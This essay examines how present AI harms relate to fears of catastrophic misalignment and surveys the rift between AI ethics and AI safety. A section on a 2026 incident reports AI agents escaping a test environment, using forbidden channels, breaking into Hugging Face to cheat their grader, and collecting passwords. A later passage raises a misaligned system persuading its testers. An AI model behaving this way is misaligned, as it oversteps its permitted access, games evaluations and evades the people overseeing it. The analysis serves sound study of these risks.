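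So small faults sometimes spread, but nobody can yet predict when. A campaigner can fairly cite these experiments as a reason not to dismiss small faults. They don't support the claim that a chatbot that gives bad car advice will end up wanting to kill people. Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 good examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

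The hacking incident that METR investigated took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Some of the agents got out of the test environment, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, a main reason was to cheat by finding the answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents mostly discussed tasks from those 198. Many already had the answer they needed but continued the attack for days because they believed the grader would require more. It didn't, and the extra effort did not improve their scores.

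This kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and the training had rewarded it. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. If it did, the incident is an example of the shared-cause link, because OpenAI used passed tests as a proxy for skill and this contributed to a crime at another company.

It is the strongest evidence of misalignment among the failures described here. Nobody had staged it as a test of whether models would misbehave. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Häggström's argument about acquiring resources predicts something like this. Such behaviour would be much less likely if training reliably gave systems the aims their makers intended.

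This evidence has limits. The agents had been assigned to attack software, so attacking more of it was a smaller step than it would be for a customer-service bot. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, and it had never released the main model. The agents were also trying to pass an exam, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were seeking power over people. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* fairly describes the case as an agent pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended.

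Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although its own timeline starts in May. Readers have to rely largely on OpenAI for the most important question here, how the models acquired these habits.

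### Bias without a mistaken goal

Many unfair systems have nothing wrong with their goals. *Toward equitable digital health* lists three usual sources of bias in medical software: unrepresentative data, badly chosen inputs and the wrong objective. A program trained on patients at big-city hospitals may do badly with rural patients. Its makers wanted accurate diagnoses and trained it to give them, but they used unrepresentative data. Adding more rural patients to the data would help, and we learn almost nothing from this case about systems with aims of their own.

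The categories overlap. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* puts the use of cost to represent need under "label bias", meaning a biased stand-in for what the program should predict, while *Toward equitable digital health* puts it under badly chosen inputs. A better stand-in still wouldn't fix the deeper injustice, because Black patients had less access to care before anyone wrote the program, and correcting it wouldn't bring doctors closer to them.

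Other systems don't work. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them, a father of two, had to file for bankruptcy. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from his case and draws on 283 failures from 2012 to 2021. In Idaho, developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and used the rest to build a program that set limits on disabled people's Medicaid support. Raji and colleagues use such cases to argue against the fear of misalignment, which they say assumes that the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated goal and that the only difficulty is choosing the goal. They called worries about losing control extremely premature.

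The argument was better in 2022 than it is now. Agents that can break into another company's systems plainly work, in the sense that frightens people. But Raji and colleagues are still right about MIDAS. A program that accuses innocent people because it is broken is weak evidence of misalignment, though it is good evidence that governments will buy software without checking it. (Someone who fears gradual disempowerment might find that alarming for a different reason.)

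Even when it works well, a biased program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied doesn't plan. It takes in a patient's record and puts out a score. They could compare its scores with patients' actual illnesses without wondering whether it was behaving better because somebody was watching, a possibility that researchers who test agents have to consider. We therefore can't learn much from evidence of bias about the most dangerous kind of misalignment, in which a system conceals its aims or resists correction.

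The remedies differ too. The hospital program needed a different thing to predict. OpenAI responded to its incident with stricter isolation, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and tighter control over access to them, but these measures would not have helped the hospital program's patients. Comparing the stand-in with a separate measure of what people want is useful in both cases. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had signs of illness as well as bills. An engineer can do it by reading a program that a model has marked as repaired. If future systems do work that no human can judge, there may be nothing to compare the stand-in with, so success in correcting biased software offers only limited reassurance.

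### Who chose the goal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) disputes the picture suggested by the word "misaligned", in which a designer meant well and the machine misunderstood. The paper compares real failures with a well-known list of AI safety problems, which defines an accident as a system departing from what its designer intended.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the person at the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for what looks like a technical fault and an inattentive supervisor, because managers could check on their drivers and rarely did.

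Raji and Dobbe also point out that whoever controls a system can knowingly choose a goal that benefits them and harms somebody else. For example, a benefits office that wants to spend less might buy a program that turns down valid claims. The program does what the office wants, so by the usual definition it is aligned, even though the people it turns down go hungry. If a campaigner calls it misaligned, the head of the office can blame the computer for what the office chose to do.

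The same question arises about chatbots. If a chatbot flatters its users, the company has made a mistake if it wants them to be better off, but it may be getting what it wanted if it wants them to spend longer in the app. Christian's account fits the first case much better than the second. In the second case, the cause that flattery might share with a catastrophe is the company's incentive, and the evidence for it would come from internal emails and sales targets rather than from experiments on models.

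Raji and Dobbe's argument also applies to the Hugging Face incident. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a forbidden channel and reach the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. With better communication, the company might have prevented the attack. The agents would still have been trying to cheat, though, just as Uber's software would still have missed the pedestrian if the driver had been watching the road. Good managers can keep a faulty system from hurting anyone as long as they can stop it. People who fear misalignment worry about systems that managers couldn't stop, so the fault itself matters to them, however well the company is run.

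## From misinformation to the loss of collective control

Managers, regulators and voters can stop a dangerous AI system only if they find out what it is doing and agree on a response. Some people fear that AI is already making both harder. They argue that AI makes false or manipulative content cheap to produce, so people believe false things or stop trusting true ones. Society then struggles to act together and fails to govern powerful AI, or AI ends up steering society. The proposed link is causal, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

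The argument often treats three different problems as one. Suppose a voter sees a fake video of a candidate for mayor taking a bribe. This is false content, which works only if it reaches her and she believes it. A week later, a campaign's chatbot spends 15 minutes giving her reasons to oppose a new tram line. This is persuasion by conversation, and it could work even if every reason were true. On election day, she asks the chatbot she uses for everything how to vote, and follows its advice. She now depends on AI for her judgement, although nobody may have tried to mislead her. Labelling the fake video would not address the second or third problem.

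### AI content in recent elections

Good evidence supports the claim that AI has made such content cheap and common. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

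*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, emails and posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. State laws on deceptive AI content seem to have made a modest difference at most, and only in federal races. But the researchers counted everything that looked AI-made, whether true or false, so an accurate policy page edited with a chatbot would also count.

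Harmful deepfakes may get only a small share of views. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the days around the vote. It flagged 5.9 per cent of the images as AI-made, and about half of those were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. On X, politically harmful fakes received 0.1 per cent of all views. The detector had missed about a fifth of the fakes in an earlier test, so the true figures are probably a little higher. The researchers were more worried by realistic images that could pass for news, which were rare but drew more views than most other political fakes.

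*Generative Propaganda* (2025) likewise describes deceptive uses of AI in the 2024 elections as more limited than researchers had expected. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI that year. The 2026 American midterms were a harder test because campaigns spent far more on AI ads. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still listed AI's effectiveness as an open question.

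### Why cheaper lies may not find more believers

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They answered worries that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Most people see little of it, and the small minority who seek it out consume most of it and can already find more than they have time to read. On quality, anyone who wants to deceive can put a false caption on a real photograph, which is free and often works. On tailoring, a message written for one person still has to reach that person, and there is little evidence that tailored political messages persuade people much better than ordinary ones. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute,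 Simon said that they did not mean to dismiss all concerns about the technology.

The Canadian figures fit this argument well. The argument is weaker when people don't choose what they see. Someone watching a football match isn't looking for a fake video of a Senate candidate, but a well-funded campaign can put one in the advertising break. Demand can also change suddenly. If the power fails across a region and nobody knows why, nearly everyone will want news, including people who normally ignore rumours. And Simon, Altay and Mercier were writing about misinformation, so their argument doesn't cover what happens when people ask a chatbot for help with something else and end up discussing politics.

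### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned accounts behind two foreign propaganda campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the campaigns worked.

The Russian operators set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts of audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

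The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of them, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

So the comments, which AI can produce most easily, had the least success. The operators did better when they relied on the credibility of real editors and researchers, as propagandists did long before AI. OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled older ones, though AI made some of the work easier. This supports the view that attention and trust are scarcer than content. However, OpenAI can report only on the campaigns it caught. A more skilful group, or one running an open model on its own computers, would not appear in its report. An official denial is also evidence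 that a claim spread, but not of how many people believed it.

### Distrust, and warnings that add to it

People can also go wrong by rejecting things that are true. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media generally than to change what people think of one candidate. If so, counting how many people believed a particular fake would miss most of the damage.

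Warnings about misinformation can do similar damage. Emma Hoes and colleagues ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong for *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). They showed participants fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, or news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot fake videos, and led them to think that real videos were fake.

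A campaigner who uses misinformation to argue for a larger danger may add to the harm she is warning about if she tells people they can't believe anything they see any more. Such warnings also make surveys harder to interpret. If trust in news falls during a year when fakes and warnings both multiply, we can't tell from the fall alone how much of it the fakes caused. She could still warn people honestly by describing particular fakes and saying how common they are. "About one view in a thousand" is less exciting than "a flood of deepfakes", but it gives listeners less reason to distrust everything else they see.

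### What a chatbot can do in a quarter of an hour

Conversation is a more powerful tool than a fake picture. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the chatbots moved them by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every effective technique would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.5. One model was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

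Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than one point. Packing the conversation with claims that a person could in principle check did work, but it also made some models less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a rule against lying might leave most of a chatbot's persuasive power in place.

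A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 leading competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, and when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, it raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

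The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. (The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect.)

We can estimate what this would mean for a whole country:

average change in opinion = share of people who have the conversation × average change in each of them

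If a campaign got 5 per cent of voters to take part, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until the election, average opinion would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points out of 100. On the day of the conversations, the shift would be about 0.6 points. Either shift might matter in a very close contest, but both are far from a loss of collective control. The 5 per cent is invented and may be too high. Participants in the 2026 experiments talked about policy for a median of 14 minutes because researchers were paying them. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) reports that campaigns' use of chatbots is increasing, so better figures on how long voters will talk to them should follow.

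### Relying on AI for judgement

The calculation changes if people seek out the chatbot themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Xinhua cites a survey of American voters in which one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, although only 1 per cent considered it their most credible source of election information. Political groups have begun to track chatbots' answers about candidates and to advise candidates on how to change them.

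Whether this is bad depends on what people would otherwise rely on. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A voter who asked one about rigged voting machines would probably get better information than from an angry neighbour. But if she asked whether the video of the bribe was real, she might be worse off than if she had admitted she didn't know.

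Dependence also gives a few companies a kind of influence that no fake video could give them. A developer could change what a model says about immigration, and millions of people would hear the new version the next morning. Many might not notice if it were wrong. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, whether listeners felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation).

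Still, relying on a source is different from losing one's judgement. Most of us rely on doctors and weather forecasters without being able to do their jobs. The danger grows if people can no longer check what the chatbot tells them, or if every alternative gets its answers from the same few models. The usage figures don't measure how close anyone is to either situation.

### From a confused public to ungoverned AI

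There is good evidence that misleading content can weaken cooperation, though the best of it isn't about AI. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that posts fact-checkers had flagged as false did little to reduce Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. They estimated that unflagged sceptical posts reduced it 46 times as much, because far more people saw them. Many of these posts were accurate but misleading, such as news reports of a healthy doctor who died soon after his vaccination. So misleading content can make it harder for a society to protect itself, even if false content plays only a small part.

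The step from there to ungoverned AI is the weakest in the argument. Misinformation is common in the United States and trust is low, yet large majorities in both parties agreed in the September poll that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. If the government fails to act, lobbying or fear of falling behind China may explain it better than confusion among voters. Distrust could even help, since people who don't believe what AI companies say may be more in favour of regulating them.

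Some propagandists have tried to interfere. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes banning accounts, probably based in China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. But plenty of Americans make the same complaint sincerely, so it would be hard to tell how much the fake comments added.

A shorter route to losing control doesn't involve the public. A misaligned system trying to avoid restrictions might only have to persuade the few dozen people who test it. Their job is to talk to it for hours, so it would already have their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility in their 2026 paper. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics, and trained auditors who expect manipulation may be much harder to persuade. Even so, someone who fears AI's powers of persuasion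 has more reason to worry about its influence on these testers than about fake videos on X.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that several social harms could together lead to a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether misinformation by itself could lead to catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. The *decisive* hypothesis is that the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to do so. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.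 Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate.

The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, as when one failed power station overloads the next. Feedback loops then amplify it. For example, a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Finally, the system may reach a threshold where a small push causes a sudden, large change. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. A superintelligent system would disturb all of them from a single source and remove whatever might hold it back. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the disturbances combine and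 make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

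Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

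### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would be too much. A footnote lists what anyone setting a threshold should consider, such as historical trends and expert opinion, but Kasirzadeh leaves the task for later work. That is understandable in a philosophy paper, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If trust in news fell by ten points next year, a believer could say we were closer to the threshold, and if it then rose by five, call the improvement temporary. Kasirzadeh considers the related complaint that the model is too complex to be useful, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it gives us reason to monitor how harms interact. But monitoring is of limited use to regulators if they don't know what level of harm is dangerous.

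Societies also recover between shocks. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes local recoveries, but its overall trend is towards greater fragility, and that trend needs evidence. People may learn to check videos, newspapers may find ways to prove that a photograph is real, and a bank that loses money to a hacker usually improves its security. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair the damage, so a researcher who counts the harms but not the repairs will find that things are getting worse whether or not they are.

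The word "existential" is also a problem. Kasirzadeh raises the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated. The pandemic does show that a local crisis can spread everywhere within weeks, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be permanent. A world with less trust, less privacy and more unemployment would be worse to live in, but calling its decline existential doesn't explain why people could never reverse it. Kasirzadeh also makes a weaker claim, that accumulated harms might lead to a catastrophe that isn't existential. The wars in the story could kill enough people for that, even if the survivors rebuilt everything.

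### Part of the catastrophe or only its background

Imagine two houses with rotten beams. An ordinary winter gale blows the first one down. We would naturally say the rot destroyed it, because any other gale would have done the same. A lorry drives into the second house and demolishes it. The rot may have made the damage worse, but a sound house would probably have fallen too.

Kasirzadeh defines social harms as ones that weaken society, and argues that once society is fragile, a modest disturbance could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The disturbance in the story of 2040 is a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, which would be a disaster even in a very trusting society. Disinformation in the story mainly makes it harder for people to restore order afterwards. That can still matter a great deal, because a failed recovery may make a disaster permanent. A speaker could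 fairly use the story to say that misinformation could make a disaster harder to recover from, but not that misinformation is how the disaster starts.

Evidence could show which picture is more accurate. If harms are accumulating, shocks of similar size should do more damage each time, and recovery should take longer. Scientists look for this slower recovery in lakes and climates that may be near a tipping point. If societies keep recovering as fast as before, present harms are at most a background condition. Researchers could also check whether the harms make one another worse. They might follow towns where automation has closed a large employer, and see whether people there become easier to mislead and then find it harder to agree on what to do next. If each harm rises and falls separately, the harms are not forming a spiral.

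It would help to know whether small triggers have started to have large effects, and power cuts, bank failures and disputed elections happen often enough to compare. For instance, after an election with a lot of fake content, pollsters could measure whether trust in the vote count recovers before the next election or starts lower each time.

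## The split between AI ethics and AI safety

If ordinary harms can add up to a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh argues, people who study those harms and people who study catastrophe have good reason to work together. Mostly they don't, and some have quarrelled in public for years. The quarrel affects how people interpret attempts to link the two concerns. When a safety campaigner says that AI is taking our jobs and will soon take our future, a listener from AI ethics may suspect that the campaigner mentions jobs only to draw attention to catastrophe.

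### How the quarrel began

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described AI experts as already divided into "presentists" and "futurists". Baum thought they should argue instead about whether to develop AI for its intellectual interest or for the benefit of society. Those who favored the benefit of society could then work together on both near-term and long-term problems. A year later, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

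In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. The answers can differ. If a police force uses today's face recognition to identify protesters, people might still be afraid to protest fifty years from now. A researcher who studies this is working on both present technology and distant effects.

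Some of the later bitterness goes back to a paper about language models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that such models piece together word patterns without understanding them, and warned about biased training text and environmental costs. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. (She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.)

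In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter attracted over 30,000 signatures. The letter combined the two sets of worries. Its questions included whether we should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*).

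The letter also cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its support, but its authors rejected the letter before the month was over. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as labelling AI-made media. But they thought fearmongering about imaginary digital minds had overshadowed these proposals, and that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing to workers and to the people whose data they took.

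Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that a family of ideologies gave rise to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to transform human nature, and longtermists give great moral weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies back to eugenics, and say that AGI's builders use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do.

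People in AI safety replied that this lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. They are right that an idea's origins don't show how dangerous AI is. But those origins might help explain why so many people who fear AGI have gone to work building it.

### Each side's case

People in AI ethics start from harms they can document. In a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Companies and governments cause these harms by choosing to build or buy particular systems, so they could choose differently. The people who suffer most usually have the least power. On this view, exaggerating what AI can do is harmful too. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s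 Already Here* (2026) blames exaggeration for the premature use of AI in war and health care, and for making people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

People in AI safety worry about a disaster that might leave nobody to document it. AI is improving at an unpredictable pace, and no one has a method that reliably aligns a powerful system's aims with ours, so if society waits for proof, it may act too late. Some of them compare working only on today's harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also complain, as Bristow and colleagues report, that critics call them alarmists or a religion instead of showing where their argument fails.

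The *Titanic* comparison is a poor one to use with someone from AI ethics. It assumes that disaster is coming, which is the point in dispute, and it makes serious harms, such as a wrongful arrest based on a computer's mistake, seem trivial. But it shows how much depends on the probability of disaster. Someone who shared the safety side's estimate would find it hard to work on anything else.

### How capable AI is

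Bristow and colleagues suggest that one disagreement underlies many of the others. People in AI safety generally think that if the technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. People in AI ethics generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. People's views on this affect how urgent they consider the problem, how much money they would spend on it, and whether they believe the other side is sincere.

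The AI systems of 2026 have made some of the sceptics' factual claims out of date. Critics used to dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) summarises Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) as arguing that AI is no more than elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents citations. Someone who believed this would not have expected OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment, work together and break into Hugging Face. Language models still produce their output one piece at a time, but this doesn't limit what they can do in the way the critics thought.

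The description of existential risk from AI as "purely hypothetical" also needs revising. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people argue about risk in public, quotes *The Washington Post* using the phrase in 2023. Human extinction from AI is still hypothetical, but AI agents have already escaped their developers' control for a few days.

Other sceptical claims have held up better. Phillips quotes the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who asked in September by what mechanism AI would kill everyone on earth. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show such a mechanism, because breaking into computers is very different from killing eight billion people. Companies have also trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 since the pause letter, and no catastrophe has followed. The letter asked for time and didn't predict a disaster at that level, but anyone who read it as a prediction has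 reason to reconsider.

### Values, remedies and standing

Agreement about the facts would not end the quarrel. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would clear 1,000 people whom a faulty program had accused of fraud. The second would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 lives on average:

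8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

A utilitarian, who wants to do the most good in total, would choose the second programme even without counting future generations. Someone else could accept the same numbers and choose the first, because the accused are among the worst off and their own government wronged them. Bristow and colleagues find that AI safety's research agenda reflects mainly utilitarian values, while AI ethics' agenda shows a stronger concern for equality and for people who already carry the heaviest burdens. This disagreement matters only if the government can achieve the one in a million, and many people in AI ethics doubt that anyone can estimate such a number.

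The two sides also favour different remedies. AI ethics researchers tend to want appeals against automated decisions, legal responsibility for companies, and a say for the people a system affects. AI safety researchers tend to want technical ways to inspect and control models. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes an engineer's complaint about the first approach, that a call for "justice" doesn't specify what to change in a model. An ethics researcher could answer that a perfectly controllable model still does whatever its owner wants.

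Safety and ethics researchers sometimes favor conflicting remedies. A safety researcher may want to stop companies from releasing models that anyone can download and alter, since terrorists could alter them too. An ethics researcher may want such releases, because otherwise a few companies would decide who can use AI and on what terms. But Gebru and Torres propose that developers give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks that engineers can test, which many people who fear extinction would also welcome.

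The split also involves grievances about money and standing, which nobody can settle by measuring what a model can do. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics see AI safety as richer, better organised, and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some in AI safety dispute that there is an imbalance. People in AI ethics also remember that companies punished some of them for raising concerns, and that safety researchers with newer concerns got the attention that people in ethics had struggled to get. Safety researchers, in turn, have faced ridicule.

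The subject was so contentious in 2024 that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and thanked nobody by name. That was considerate, but readers can't check the claims that depend on those references.

### More than two sides

Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps only to argue that most people don't fit into them. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether releasing models openly is dangerous, and much else. Someone can expect very capable AI and still worry mainly about the power of the companies that own it. Many groups belong to neither camp, including computer security professionals, open-source programmers, and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster.

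Jacobin, a left-wing American magazine, published three incompatible views within nine days in September 2026. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage. Phillips argued the next day that the danger is real, and that unions and governments should confront it. A week later, Branko Marcetic wrote that there was no need to wait for a catastrophe when AI was already causing havoc. Evidently, we can't tell what a writer thinks about AI risk just from knowing he is a socialist.

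So campaigners shouldn't assume that someone who cares about biased software dismisses the risk of extinction. But the two camps do exist. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that they come from different academic traditions and in many cases have hardly interacted, and we can check this by looking at what researchers publish and with whom.

### What the research papers show

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers. The 1,775 on AI ethics came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took the other 1,780 from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

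They asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. They treated 1 or 2 as low. Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536.

| Kind of paper | Engagement | Integration | Number |
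|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | low | low | 3,373 |
| Coexisting | low | high | 72 |
| Bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Confronting | high | low | 32 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4 per cent of the total. To check the model's classifications, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: 100 random ones that it had classed as disengaged, and all 172 that it had first put in the other three groups. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found those reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are less reassuring than they look because the model's reasons had influenced the human scores.

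"Disengaged" is also a broader category than its name suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores don't measure intent. A paper on making image recognition work in fog will get a low score because its topic is unrelated to either side. About 21 per cent of ethics papers and 34 per cent of safety papers mentioned the other field in passing and still counted as disengaged. Judging whether the two fields are unusually divided would also require a comparison with other neighbouring fields. Perhaps 95 per cent of papers on heart disease don't seriously discuss cancer research, but that wouldn't be evidence of a schism.

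Among the smaller groups, bridging papers outnumbered confronting ones by almost two to one. People who know the quarrel from social media may therefore think it more typical than it is, though the study didn't cover social media or online forums, where a lot of the quarrelling happens. Of the 32 confronting papers, 26 came from AI ethics. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's whole approach, though under 2 per cent of papers in either field did so. Safety papers were more likely to put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing the other field's arguments.

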